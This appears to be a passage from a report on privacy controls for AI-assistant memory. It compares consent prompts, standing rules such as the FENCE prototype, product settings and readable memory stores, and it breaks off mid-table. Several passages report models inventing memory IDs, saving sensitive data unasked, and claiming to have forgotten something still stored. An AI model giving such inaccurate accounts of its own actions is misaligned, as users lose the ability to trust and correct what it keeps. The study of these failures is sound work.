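The simplest remedy is to group requests together. Augment collects them in a summary after the assistant's turn, and Seeq lets up to 20 wait. A weekly list would hold 12 or 13 entries at the highest estimate. The user could read it at a convenient time and might notice patterns across requests. But by Friday Dana may not recall why Monday's entry exists, and in the meantime the assistant either does without the memory or uses it before she has agreed. Seeq also limits approved memories to 20, which keeps the total work small. People in the ChatGPT sample who had any memories averaged about 32 each, so a limit that low would force a general assistant to drop many memories.

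MemoryPlugin recommends filtering suggestions before anybody sees them, because models make mistakes that a tired person will approve. When the company asks a model which old memories to delete, the model sometimes makes up IDs for memories that don't exist. The software therefore checks every ID against the list it gave the model and discards the whole suggestion if one doesn't match. This protects users from faulty suggestions, but it doesn't filter out accurate suggestions for memories they would rather not have stored.

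A provider might also train a model to predict which memories a user would approve, then ask only about the doubtful ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want assistants to use their memories, argues that a predicted preference is not consent to collect or keep anything, and that what a model learns from many people may not fit a particular user. A provider can reasonably use predictions to decide which requests to show first, but if it uses them to skip requests, it is again guessing what people want without asking them.

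Attribution Shield, a prototype from Dash and colleagues, works before the user sends a message. It uses a language model to predict what ChatGPT's memory would save. If the prediction looks sensitive, the tool is meant to warn the user and suggest another wording, such as changing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" If the user sends the second version, neither the memory store nor the chat log records that the user smokes. An approval request can keep that fact out of the memory store but not out of the chat log. Attribution Shield would have suited Dana because the assistant could have written a polite request for Thursday mornings off without knowing why she wanted them.

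The evidence for the prototype is thin. The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 messages from their existing data, with no live users. Two of them judged that nearly all the reworded messages revealed less about the writer, and that 87% to 91% remained as useful, depending on how they had prepared the model. The team also measured how closely ChatGPT's replies matched its original ones. Replies to the original message without the earlier conversation scored 0.79, while replies to the reworded messages scored 0.63 and 0.57. The researchers call these results comparable, which seems generous.

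Some questions need their personal details to get a useful answer. One message in the study gives the writer's age, symptoms and blood-sugar result and asks whether she might have diabetes. Without those facts, she would get only generic advice. Warnings could also be more tiring than the approvals they are meant to replace. GPT-4o, the model that prepared the data, found something personal to reword in at least 12,784 of the 22,971 messages. A warning each time would interrupt more than half of the messages, about six times as often as approval requests. A model also has to process the original message to reword it. The researchers used their institute's own servers, but a user at home would have to run a fairly large model or trust another company with the text.

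Asking only about sensitive entries looks more promising. About 7% of the memories in the sample fell into the categories that EU law protects most strictly, such as health and sexual orientation. At that rate, requests would fall from 650 a year to about 48, or fewer than one a week, and few people would tire of that. But software can't reliably recognise sensitive information, as Mistral admits. When two of the researchers labelled 100 memories by hand for personal and specially protected data, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time on average.

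A provider can allow for this by asking whenever the software is unsure. Even if that doubled the number of requests, the user would see about two a week, and an unnecessary question does much less harm than a diagnosis saved without asking. The filter still can't catch an entry that looks harmless by itself, such as "Dana prefers cool destinations."

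## Standing rules about what may not be remembered

An assistant that asks only about sensitive entries still interrupts people, and the provider still decides what counts as sensitive. Under a third view, users decide once which subjects or contexts are off limits, and the software enforces their choice in every later conversation. Dana might choose "nothing about my health" or "nothing from my work chats anywhere else."

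A rule like this also works when the user isn't thinking about memory. Some people surveyed for *What should AI forget?* had told an assistant more than they intended while distressed, short of sleep or intoxicated. Someone in that state is unlikely to open a temporary chat first and may press yes to any approval request.

### Contextual integrity

Much of this work is based on contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 law review article. She holds that each setting has norms for how information should move between people, so privacy isn't the same as secrecy. A patient expects a doctor to pass on symptoms to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

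Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, use the theory to study disabled people's conversations with AI assistants. It describes any flow of information by its type, sender, recipient and subject (the person it is about), and by a "transmission principle," the conditions under which the information passes. A flow violates privacy when it departs from the established norms of the setting where the person shared the information. Dana's case looks like this:

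| | Help with the email | Holiday suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Subject | Dana | Dana |
| Sender | Dana | The memory store |
| Recipient | The assistant and its provider | The assistant and its provider |
| Transmission principle | For this email | Kept for any later request |

The conditions under which Dana disclosed the illness have changed, although nobody new has learned about it. Someone who thinks of privacy only as a matter of who knows would find nothing wrong. Taheri and colleagues describe memory in general as turning a brief disclosure, limited to one task, into one that is lasting and available everywhere.

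Whether an AI tool saves or shares data can matter a great deal to people. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if it shared the images with a technology company.

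The theory can't settle whether the holiday suggestion was wrong because it relies on established norms. General-purpose assistants have few, since people use the same chat window for medical questions, office work and late-night worries. Some people in Dana's position would welcome the advice about heat. A standing rule lets each user set the norm themselves.

Contextual integrity also suggests that rules about settings should fit better than rules about subjects, since a diagnosis belongs in a question about medication and not in a work email. But software can probably recognise a subject more easily than a setting, and the most developed prototype bases its rules on subjects.

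### Fifteen kinds of information people wanted forgotten

To find out which subjects people would choose, *What should AI forget?* recruited 146 adults in the United States through Prolific, an online panel. All had used an assistant for at least a month and had told it something they later wanted it to forget. They described 179 such incidents, leaving out the exact sensitive content.

Three researchers independently labelled the same 30 incidents by the kind of information involved and agreed on 14 categories. Two researchers then labelled the rest and added a fifteenth. The last 50 participants produced no new categories. When the two applied the final list independently, their agreement was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

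The categories go well beyond the special categories in EU law and the sensitive information listed in California's privacy law.

| Legal status | Categories in the study |
|---|---|
| Special categories in EU law | Health; intimate body and sexual information; cultural and ethnic background; ideological beliefs |
| Partly covered by legal lists | Personal identifying information; financial information; legal and administrative proceedings |
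| No direct counterpart | Career-sensitive information; romantic relationships; family and close relations; risky relationships with other people; emotionally vulnerable disclosures; negative self-image; adverse or traumatic events; stigmatized or taboo activities |

The categories in the last row cover much of what people talk about when they ask for personal advice. They also depend more on circumstances than legal categories do. A user may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job while employed. A filter that looks only for health, religion and account numbers would miss the job search.

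The researchers don't report how common each category was, because they recruited only people who already had something they wanted forgotten. The survey also captures only concerns people had noticed. Dana could have reported the diagnosis, but probably not "Dana prefers cool destinations," because she wouldn't know the assistant had written it.

### How FENCE applies a rule

The same researchers built a prototype called FENCE, which checks conversations before anything from them can enter memory. New users see the fifteen categories, all of them ticked, and untick any that they want the assistant to remember. From then on, a language model called Qwen3.5-9B, which runs locally, reads each message and identifies any categories it falls under. If one of them is protected, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory, although the assistant can still use it to answer. Each conversation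 is in one of three states:

| State | Can it enter memory? | Does it stay in the chat history? |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing (the default when a rule applies) | No | For 24 hours, or three days or a week if the user prefers; FENCE then deletes it |
| Protected | No | Yes |
| Normal | Yes | Yes |

A banner above the message box names the categories that FENCE detected, and the user can move the conversation from vanishing to protected or normal. This helps in exceptional cases, such as when a novelist wants the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past.

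With the default settings, Dana's message about the email should match the health category. FENCE would delete the chat a day later, and the assistant would not save her diagnosis or her supposed preference for cool places. But Dana would also lose the draft email unless she copied it or changed the state in time.

### The comparison with ordinary controls

Fifteen people tried FENCE in hour-long video sessions. Each also used a version with only ordinary controls, which let the user inspect and delete memories after the assistant saved them. The FENCE version had those controls plus the rules. The researchers varied which version people used first, because the order can affect the comparison. They gave each person a fictional scenario modelled on something that person had wanted an assistant to forget, and asked them to imagine not wanting the assistant to remember it.

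With the ordinary controls, only three of the fifteen people found the memory page on their own. Seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation. The sample is small, but it is direct evidence against relying on later correction, since these people were trying to remove something and most never reached the page for doing so.

After each version, participants filled in a questionnaire on how usable the system was, how much they trusted its handling of memory, how well they understood what it would remember, and how much mental effort the task took. The researchers compared each person's two sets of ratings with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which suits small samples, and corrected for making four comparisons.

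| Measure | Median, ordinary controls | Median, FENCE | People rating FENCE higher / same / lower | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 / 2 / 3 | 0.038 |
| Trust | 3 | 4 | 10 / 3 / 2 | 0.036 |
| Understanding | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 / 2 / 1 | 0.028 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 2 / 6 / 7 | 0.288 |

The first three differences are statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but the difference in effort is not. Based on the interviews, this may be because people worried less about what the assistant might remember but had to think about which categories to protect and when to step in.

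These results show that people liked the rules on first use, but not that the rules would serve them well for a year. The researchers had chosen participants who already wanted an assistant to forget something, and participants may have guessed which version the team had built. The team also argues that protection didn't make the assistant less useful, because participants agreed more strongly that the FENCE version met their needs. But an hour is too short for participants to find that they need a memory the assistant never saved.

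Four participants protected all fifteen categories, which the researchers take as a sign of how much people may want to exclude. But every category was ticked by default, so some of the four may have left the list unchanged. The other eleven changed the list, so most participants were willing to make the choice at least once.

### The rules that products already offer

No major assistant offers anything as detailed as FENCE, but several let users keep a conversation, a project or a group of subjects out of memory. The main rules as of autumn 2026 appear in Anthropic's help page for Claude and in three OpenAI pages, *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, *Projects in ChatGPT* and *Using locked chats in ChatGPT*.

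| Rule | When the user must choose it | What it blocks | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat | Before the chat begins | New memories from the chat, and training on it | Use of existing memories, unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message |
| Claude incognito chat | At the start of the chat | New memories, use of old ones, and later searches of the chat | A copy that Anthropic keeps for a time |
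| Claude chat with memory off | Before the first message | New memories and use of old ones | The chat itself, which Claude can find in later searches |
| ChatGPT project-only memory | When creating the project, or later | Movement of information between the project and other chats | Sharing among chats in the same project |
| ChatGPT locked chat | At any time after the chat exists | Personalization of regular chats with messages sent while it is locked | Anything ChatGPT remembered before the lock |
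| Claude's sensitive-topics rule | On by default | Memories about health, ethnicity, religion, politics, gender identity and similar subjects | The chat itself |

Users have to choose the first three before the conversation starts, so a temporary chat would have helped Dana only if she had foreseen mentioning her illness.

A user can also save a temporary chat, which turns it into a regular chat that ChatGPT may draw on in full if memory is on. OpenAI may keep an unsaved temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*, and companies on its Enterprise plan can extend that period.

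Project-only memory comes closest to contextual integrity because it separates contexts rather than subjects. Dana could put everything about her illness in one project, where chats could build on one another without affecting her work emails or holiday plans. She could also switch an existing project to project-only memory, and ChatGPT would then remove that project's information from the memory it uses elsewhere, though this may take a few hours. But OpenAI offers no setting that covers all projects at once, and users can't see a list of what a project remembers. Dana also has to put each conversation in the right place, because project-only memory doesn't cover a diagnosis she mentions in a general chat about time off.

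Locked chats, which OpenAI began rolling out on 20 October 2026, hide a conversation from ChatGPT's regular history and search behind a four-digit PIN. *ChatGPT's latest feature will keep your chats shielded from prying eyes* (McNeal, 2026) compares them to the locked folder in Google Photos. The PIN helps against a partner or colleague who picks up the phone, but it is easy to mistake for stronger protection. It doesn't change how OpenAI stores the conversation or whether it can train on it (Tronco, 2026, *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*). In workplace accounts, locked chats still appear in the logs available for compliance checks (OpenAI, 2026, *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes*). If the user later unlocks the chat permanently, ChatGPT may use the full conversation for regular memory.

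Claude's sensitive-topics rule is the closest to a standing rule in FENCE's sense, and users don't have to think of it in advance. The first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, the user sees a notice with an option to change the setting. Whatever the user chooses, Claude won't save some information, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Anthropic uses the example of a gluten allergy to explain why it gives users a choice, since some people would want Claude to remember the allergy when it plans meals. But one switch covers all the sensitive topics, so somebody who turns it on for the allergy also allows memories about their religion and politics. The rule's published list also omits several of the survey's categories, such as negative self-image, emotional vulnerability and trouble with other people.

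Claude also has a rule that applies in certain chats without the user having to choose it. Anthropic designed Claude to save nothing from a chat to memory once it has used someone's linked financial accounts there, and not to search that chat later. The software can identify these chats with certainty because it opens the accounts itself. Providers could apply the same rule to chats that use a health app or a work calendar.

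Providers can redefine their standing rules, and two of these rules loosened in 2026. When OpenAI introduced temporary chats alongside memory in 2024, it promised that they "won't use memory," but by late August 2026 they could. Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT*, a report for the technology site Notebookcheck, found the new personalization menu even on a free account in Germany. Personalization is now on by default in temporary chats, so someone who learned the old rule and doesn't notice the menu will get replies shaped by their memories. Claude used to keep a separate memory for each project, but it can now use a project's memory in chats outside it unless the user turns off "Use account memory" for that project. Both changes make the assistants more convenient, but neither provider had to ask people who were relying on the old rules. *What should AI forget?* recommends that providers announce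 such changes and publish numbered versions of their rules.

### What disabled users wanted

Taheri and colleagues interviewed twelve disabled adults in the United States, including people who are blind, deaf or chronically ill and people with physical or mental health disabilities. Two-thirds had more than one disability. The interviewer, who is disabled herself, asked participants how they decide what to tell an assistant and what happens when it remembers.

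Memory was a relief to participants because they no longer had to explain the same need in every conversation. But it also brought their disabilities into conversations where they weren't relevant. The interviewer had seen this herself when an assistant put a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails. Participants put considerable work into separating these contexts again.

Participants generally preferred to control where a disclosure could be used, how long the assistant kept it, who had access and where a remembered fact had come from. They were less keen on a switch for each thing they said, and four of the eight who discussed such switches declined them. This supports standing rules over per-item approval, and it supports letting people limit where a fact can be used, not just whether it is kept or forgotten. Project-only memory is a rough version of such a limit. The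 evidence is modest because the interviewer introduced the design ideas herself and most participants were experienced with technology.

The interviews also reveal a problem with subject rules. Participants tended to disclose a need rather than a diagnosis, for example by asking for places they could reach in a wheelchair. A health filter might miss that request because it names no condition. If the filter did catch it, the assistant would forget what the person wanted it to remember. With FENCE's defaults, a blind user who mentions a screen reader could lose the conversation and have to explain again the next day. They could untick the health category, but that would let the assistant remember their diagnoses as well.

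### Errors in both directions

Every subject rule depends on software that can recognise the subject. FENCE tests this with 1,300 messages, of which 1,050 were written or selected to fit the fifteen categories and 250 were harmless. Three researchers judged whether each message belonged in each category, and the majority view counted as the correct answer. Four language models then made the same judgements.

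| Model | Share of correct labels it found | Share of its labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (used in FENCE) | 82% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93% | 64% |

The best models missed few protected subjects. The model that FENCE uses missed nearly one label in five, but a message can still be protected under another category. All four models raised many false alarms. Even for the three better models, about a third of the assigned labels were wrong, and that share would probably be higher in everyday use, where far fewer messages are sensitive than in this test.

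False alarms matter more because one flagged message removes the whole conversation from memory. Suppose a classifier wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary messages, a figure chosen for illustration, and its errors were independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a 20-message conversation would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, so a user who said nothing sensitive could still lose about a third of such conversations from memory.

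Better models can fix only part of this. Every model did much worse on the decisions that the three researchers disagreed about, such as whether a severe workplace injury counts as a traumatic event. The test also can't measure whether a particular user would want a message forgotten, only whether the message fits a category.

The researchers argue that false alarms are the better mistake because a user can add a missing memory later, whereas an unwanted memory is hard to undo. Providers that remember by default can argue that a missing memory is harder to fix. Which side is right depends on whether the conversation is kept. In FENCE's protected state, it stays in the history, so the user can go back and save what they need, and the researchers have the better argument. In the vanishing state, the user has a day to notice the mistake before FENCE deletes the conversation. Making "protected"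 the default would fit the researchers' argument better.

### One sentence and the whole conversation

Several participants disliked losing a whole conversation over one remark. One pointed out that a long-running chat may contain months or years of unrelated work. Another suggested removing only the identifying details and letting the assistant remember the rest.

Narrower protection makes it easier to infer what was removed. If FENCE removed only the sentence in which Dana names her illness, the assistant could still remember that she needs Thursday mornings off, hasn't told her manager why, and wants the email to sound routine. A model could infer from this that she has a medical problem. Excluding the whole conversation prevents that inference but also loses everything else in it. A compromise would be to exclude the messages around the disclosure and show the user what remains, but then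 the user has something to review again.

It is harder to stop an assistant from inferring a forbidden subject from permitted ones. Over several months, Dana might ask about cooling vests, hotels with few stairs and jobs with a short commute. A classifier that checks each message separately could reasonably allow all three, but a model that later summarises them together could infer that she has a chronic illness. To catch this, the software would have to check what the model writes into memory as well as what the user types, and harmless-looking entries could still get through.

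Information can also arrive from connected apps, so a rule that covers only typed messages would miss the clinic's reminders in Dana's Gmail. The researchers recommend applying the same rule to anything an assistant retrieves from files or other services.

None of these rules stops the provider from receiving the conversation. FENCE classifies messages locally but sends the conversation to Google's Gemini model to write the reply, and it doesn't try to address training, staff access or data breaches. A user who tells an assistant "don't remember my health" may reasonably think the company won't keep that information either. A memory rule can't guarantee that, so the provider should explain plainly in the setting what happens to the chat.

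### Relying on the model to respect context

A provider could instead store the diagnosis and train the model to use it only when appropriate. This would keep the benefits of memory, and researchers now test how well models do this. Taheri and colleagues list CIMemories, a benchmark for privacy violations involving persistent memory, and other benchmarks that measure whether stored facts come up in unrelated conversations or make a model too agreeable.

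Such a test needs correct answers about what information belongs where, and people disagree about them. One FENCE participant thought of the assistant as a stranger and didn't mind it knowing their race or religion, while another treated emotional disclosures like diary entries that the assistant should never mention again. Taheri and colleagues also cite Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, who argue that much of this research uses contextual integrity as a checklist and doesn't study the norms of real communities. And even a model that almost always leaves the diagnosis out of Dana's holiday plans gives her less certainty than a memory store that doesn't contain it.

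Users of either approach will want to check that it works. In the FENCE study, one participant using the ordinary controls asked the assistant to forget a phone number, then asked for the number to test it. The assistant replied that it didn't remember, but the number was still visible further up the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it." The researchers recommend that the software, not the model, keep a record showing which text triggered a rule, which category applied and what happened to the memory, because a model can give a plausible account that doesn't match what the system did.

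## Giving users a memory they can read and edit

An assistant's statement that it has forgotten a phone number is weak evidence that it has. The contents of its memory store are better evidence. On the fourth view, users control a memory only if they can open the store, read all of it, and change or delete any entry. With such a store, Dana doesn't have to answer a consent request while she writes to her manager, and no classifier has to recognise her illness. But she does have to check the store herself, and the page has to show her everything in it.

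### The case for opening the store

The entry "Dana prefers cool destinations" is the best argument for a memory users can read, because it could get past both a health filter and an approval request. But if Dana finds it in a list, she knows she never said it and can guess what it came from.

Users who read their stored memory can also find mistakes they would not have thought to ask about. Ding and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Kwon on memory systems that keep an outdated conclusion but lose its source. These systems did worse than ones with an empty memory, because they treated the conclusion as reliable and had no way to correct it. A user who can read the entry can correct it. Google lists editing Gemini's memory page as one option for people with a legal right to have inaccurate personal data corrected.

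Users who can copy an assistant's memory can take it to a competitor. Without a copy, someone who has spent two years telling one assistant about their work and family would have to start again if they switched. A copy also helps people who stay. When Anthropic moved Claude users to a new form of memory in 2026, those who thought Claude had forgotten something could export the old version until 9 September, but anyone who noticed a gap after that needed to have saved their own copy.

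### Lists and summaries

Products give users access to memory in several forms, which differ in how much they show, whether a user can trace an entry to its source, and whether deleting an item removes it cleanly.

| Form and example | Does the user see everything? | Can the user trace an entry? | Can the user delete one item cleanly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entries (ChatGPT's saved memories, 2024) | All saved entries, but not what ChatGPT draws from past chats | No | Yes, from the list; the chat keeps its copy |
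| Separate topics (Claude, November 2026) | All topics; Claude searches past chats separately | Not from the topic itself | Yes, from memory; the chat keeps its copy |
| Rewritten summary (ChatGPT, June 2026) | No | Not from the summary itself | Only if the user also removes the sources |
| Source labels (ChatGPT, May 2026) | No, only material behind one reply | Often, to a chat, file or email | Yes, for a saved memory or chat that the label shows |
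| Files on the user's device (Claude Code) | Everything in the files | Only if the file records it | Yes, from the file; other copies remain |
| Export and import (Claude, December 2026) | Whatever the old assistant writes out | A date at best | Yes, before importing; the old provider keeps its copy |

ChatGPT's original list is the easiest of these to check. Each entry is a short piece of text that the user can delete, and some accounts now have search, sorting and a version history. But OpenAI said at launch that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations," so Dana would see the entry about cool destinations and not which chat it came from.

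The newer summary, which OpenAI describes as a way to see the highlights of what ChatGPT knows, is harder to check. Users can type a correction or highlight a passage and correct that. According to OpenAI's help page, a detail may be missing because it is less relevant, comes from a source that ChatGPT doesn't display individually, or is "unsuitable for the summary." The last reason is troubling because OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable, and a diagnosis could easily qualify. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for more detail, which leaves Dana relying on the model's account again.

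There is still a good reason to prefer a summary, which is that it's faster to read. At the rate estimated earlier for someone who sends 20 messages a day, the old list would gain 600 to 1,300 entries in two years. Reading them at five seconds each would take between 50 minutes and nearly two hours, whereas a summary takes a minute or two. But because a summary leaves things out, users can rely on it to notice that ChatGPT has the wrong job title, but not to confirm that a diagnosis is gone.

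Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction, away from a single synthesis of the user's chats that was updated every 24 hours. Anthropic says Claude's current memory saves separate topics during the conversation, and users can open, edit or delete each one. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude takes that into account in the next conversation. A provider can therefore keep memory current without merging everything into one text. A topic may hold several facts, so Dana might need to edit out a sentence rather than delete the whole topic.

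### Gemini's Memory summary

Until late 2026, Gemini users could see only part of what it remembered about them. They could edit a list of information they had saved, but the list left out what Gemini had picked up from other chats. They could also ask Gemini what it remembered, but *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the answers were inconsistent and didn't always reveal how much it had kept.

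Google's new Memory summary page sorts Gemini's information about a user into categories such as background, relationships, work and interests. Keverenge (2026) reported on 10 November, in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, that users can edit the text directly and view a history of changes. The history could save users a lot of reading, since after checking the whole page once they can check only what is new.

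Ellis told Gemini in an Afrikaans conversation that she had two cats, and the fact appeared in her summary in English. After she typed an instruction to remove it, Gemini could no longer answer how many cats she had, but it retained the fact that she had changed her memory about cats. This is one test of one harmless fact, but a similar trace would matter to Dana. If an assistant no longer had her diagnosis but had a record that she removed something about multiple sclerosis, it would still hold most of what she wanted to delete. She would also still have to delete the original chat.

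Google officially limits the page to adults in the United States who pay for an AI plan and use English, but Gemini remembers past chats by default for many more people. Keverenge and Ellis both opened the page through Gemini's website on free accounts outside the country, so the actual limits are looser.

The page that shows what Gemini remembers also requires Keep Activity to be on. While it is on, Google may train its models on the user's chats and have people review some of them. Someone who turns it off for privacy therefore loses the page, though Gemini then has less to remember because new chats no longer enter the activity it draws on.

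Google may also bring back a clearer list. On 26 October, Oberoi and AssembleDebug (2026, *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember*) found an unfinished "Remembered items" section in the settings for text and images that users have explicitly asked Gemini to keep. A list beside the summary would make sense, because people know what they asked an assistant to remember and can tell if something is missing.

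### Labels that show where an answer came from

A source label links a reply to the stored information behind it. OpenAI announced "memory sources" for ChatGPT on 5 May 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) described them as showing "some of the context" behind a personalized answer. Users can open a listed item, mark it as relevant or not relevant, and in some cases correct or delete it.

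Labels suit people who will never read a memory page. When the assistant recommends Norway, Dana wonders why, opens the label and finds the saved diagnosis. This takes her a few seconds, at a moment when she cares about the answer.

Labels appear only after the assistant has used a memory, so Dana can't use them to find a diagnosis that hasn't yet influenced a reply but might come up in front of a colleague next week. Labels may also trace a reply back only one step. If the recommendation came from "Dana prefers cool destinations," a label could correctly name that memory and still not lead her to the diagnosis. OpenAI sensibly leaves labels out when a user shares a conversation through a link, since a friend who wants the itinerary doesn't need to see the email behind it.

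Claude does something similar when it searches past chats. Its replies cite the original conversations and give users the option to delete them. The citations cover what Claude finds by searching, not the topics in its memory.

### Files on the user's own device

The most literal version of this view gives the user the files themselves. According to Ding and colleagues, Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, reads memory files at several levels, including files for one project and files for one user, and people edit them directly. A user who wants the assistant to forget a preference deletes that line from the file. A file's location also shows where its contents apply, which most memory pages don't show.

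The survey cautions that these files enter the model's context as instructions, which the model can fail to follow. If Dana wrote "never mention my health outside this project," the assistant might still mention it. Programmers can enforce limits with hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in the assistant's work, but few people outside software would write one.

A text file comes closest to showing users everything, because no part of it is hidden, but it shows only its own contents. Deleting a line about the illness doesn't delete the conversation in which Dana first mentioned it, or any copy on the servers that run the model. The file also won't show which conversation a line came from unless a person or the software recorded that.

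Files can be stored off the user's device. When Google runs longer tasks for a Gemini user, it may save text files on a remote computer, and these can include sensitive details from connected apps. Google holds these files, but the user can clear them in the task settings.

Local files leave the user with backup and security work that a provider would otherwise do. If Dana's laptop fails and she has no backup, the memory is gone. If somebody steals it and the disk isn't encrypted, the thief can read her diagnosis in any text editor. A cloud backup protects against the first problem but creates another copy that she must remember when she wants to delete something. Programmers often keep project files in a shared repository. If the memory file is among them, every colleague who downloads the repository gets it too, and the repository's history keeps lines that the author has deleted. Some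 people will accept this work gladly, probably those who already back up their laptops. For everyone else, a provider's servers may well be safer against theft and loss, though they don't protect against the provider's own use of the data.

### Moving a memory to another assistant

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes how users could move memories into and out of Claude in December 2026. To import them, the user pastes a prompt supplied by Claude into the old assistant. The prompt contains a request for every stored memory, with dates where available, and an instruction not to "summarize, group, or omit any entries." The user can remove anything sensitive from the result before pasting it into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries. To export memories from Claude, the user can copy the topics from the settings page, or ask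 Claude to write out its memories word for word and save the answer in a file.

The great advantage of this method is that it needs no agreement between the companies. But the old assistant's model generates the list, so it may differ from the contents of the memory store. The prompt ends by asking whether the list is complete, and a model that has missed an entry may well answer yes. More can be lost when Claude imports the list, because its memory concentrates on work and may not keep unrelated personal details. Anthropic calls the feature experimental.

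The entries also arrive without their history. Dana's new assistant would receive only "Dana prefers cool destinations", perhaps with a date. If she had removed the diagnosis before importing, nothing in the new store would explain the preference, and she might forget that it reveals anything. The old provider would still have both entries until she deleted them there, so both companies would hold data about her.

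Google also lets users import chats from other AI services, which then appear in their Gemini activity. Whole conversations keep the context that a list of facts loses, but importing them gives Google everything users typed in those chats.

### Where an entry came from, and what allowed it

In June 2026, Ding and colleagues compared the public documentation of several assistants, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude Code. They found that users could inspect or delete some memories, organizations could limit them, and some products kept projects separate. The controls rarely showed where derived memories came from or what permission the assistant had to write each one.

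Lineage is the record of which stored items came from which earlier ones. With it, the page could confirm Dana's guess about cool destinations by showing that the entry came from a holiday chat that used her diagnosis. Software could use the same record to find derived copies when she deletes the diagnosis. ChatGPT's source labels provide a small part of this by linking a reply to a memory, but lineage would also link the memory to whatever produced it.

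The survey proposes recording permission in one more field, a "permission epoch" number that goes up each time someone changes what the system may do. Suppose Dana allows Claude to remember sensitive topics in May and withdraws that permission in July. Her May entries carry the number 1, and her withdrawal raises the current number to 2. The software can then find the entries marked 1 and check whether it may still use them. In ChatGPT, such a number would let users see which memories date from before April 2025, when the memory setting began to cover past conversations too.

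Many systems never record this information, so memory pages couldn't simply start displaying it. The researchers ran seven systems through nine scripted situations, such as a withdrawn permission or a request to delete an address, and scored them on 15 duties. Three systems that stored the raw text of events met seven duties each. A local installation of Mem0, which reduces events to short facts, met three. The text of the events mentioned the permission changes, but the stores had no separate place to record which permission was current. A program the researchers wrote to follow their own rules met all 15, as one would expect.

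The test was small, and most of the systems used the same modest language model. The researchers also didn't add the missing fields to Mem0 and retest it, so the results don't show how much those fields would fix. They do show that a user could read every sentence in such a store without learning whether the assistant had permission to keep it.

### Who else can read the page

If a memory page shows Dana everything, anyone who picks up her unlocked tablet can see it too. Her partner could read what Gemini lists under "relationships" and "work" instead of searching through months of chats for it. Leaving the page out wouldn't protect her, because her partner could type "What do you know about me?" and get much of the same information. Anthropic's export prompt is even more thorough. A provider could require a password for the memory page, but the protection would also need to cover those questions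 in the chat window.

Work accounts raise a harder problem because the other reader may be an employer. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, owners can't view or edit a member's individual memories, but the organization's standard data exports include them, even after an owner turns memory off. While memory is off, members can't view or delete their entries in the settings. If Dana had let Claude remember sensitive topics in such an account and an owner then turned memory off, her diagnosis could still appear in a file her employer exports, and she would be unable to find or delete it in her settings.

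## What assistants store, show and keep after deletion

Dana can read her memory page, but she can't tell from it whether anything is missing. Some outside researchers have tried to find out by reading the data exports of real ChatGPT users, which record what ChatGPT wrote about each person. Others have opened new accounts with five assistants, mentioned invented facts in conversation, and tested which facts the assistants could still recall, including after deletion.

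### What ChatGPT saved about real people

EU law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users who used this right to get their data and donated it. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe, and two-thirds were under 35. The exports record each use of "bio," the internal tool ChatGPT uses to save memories, so the researchers could match each of the 2,050 entries to the message just before it. Because they counted entries as ChatGPT wrote them, the total may include some that users later deleted. It excludes anything ChatGPT recalls from old chats without saving an entry.

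Users had asked for about 4% of the entries. The researchers sorted the contents by having GPT-4o apply the definitions in EU law to each entry.

| Content | Entries (of 2,050) | People (of the 65 with any entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, such as a name or address | 575 (28%) | 59 (91%) |
| Specially protected data, such as health or religion | 151 (7%) | 35 (54%) |

Most entries were not sensitive, but more than half of the people had at least one that was. Health accounted for 61% of the specially protected entries, followed by sexual orientation at 10%.

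These numbers are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. Users made only 84 requests in total, so even if every one had concerned a specially protected subject, ChatGPT would have saved the other 67 of the 151 such entries without being asked. GPT-4o's labels are not very reliable, but nearly half of the 151 would have to be wrong to remove the conflict, even if all the requests concerned protected subjects.

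Dash and colleagues also found that 52% of all entries described a person's state of mind, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. But nearly three-quarters of these entries concern desires, a category that includes preferences and goals, so a liking for short answers could count. Emotions appear in 153 entries, about 7% of the total, which is probably a better guide to how often ChatGPT recorded a person's intimate feelings.

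### Whether the entries were true

The researchers report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said, but 84% is the average share of each entry's words that appeared somewhere in the user's history. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a false sentence can score well if it uses common words. The history also included memories that ChatGPT had written earlier, so a mistake that ChatGPT repeated would count as grounded. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, the average share fell to 47%.

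Their other test is more informative. GPT-4o read each entry alongside the user's history and rated how well the history supported it.

| Rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
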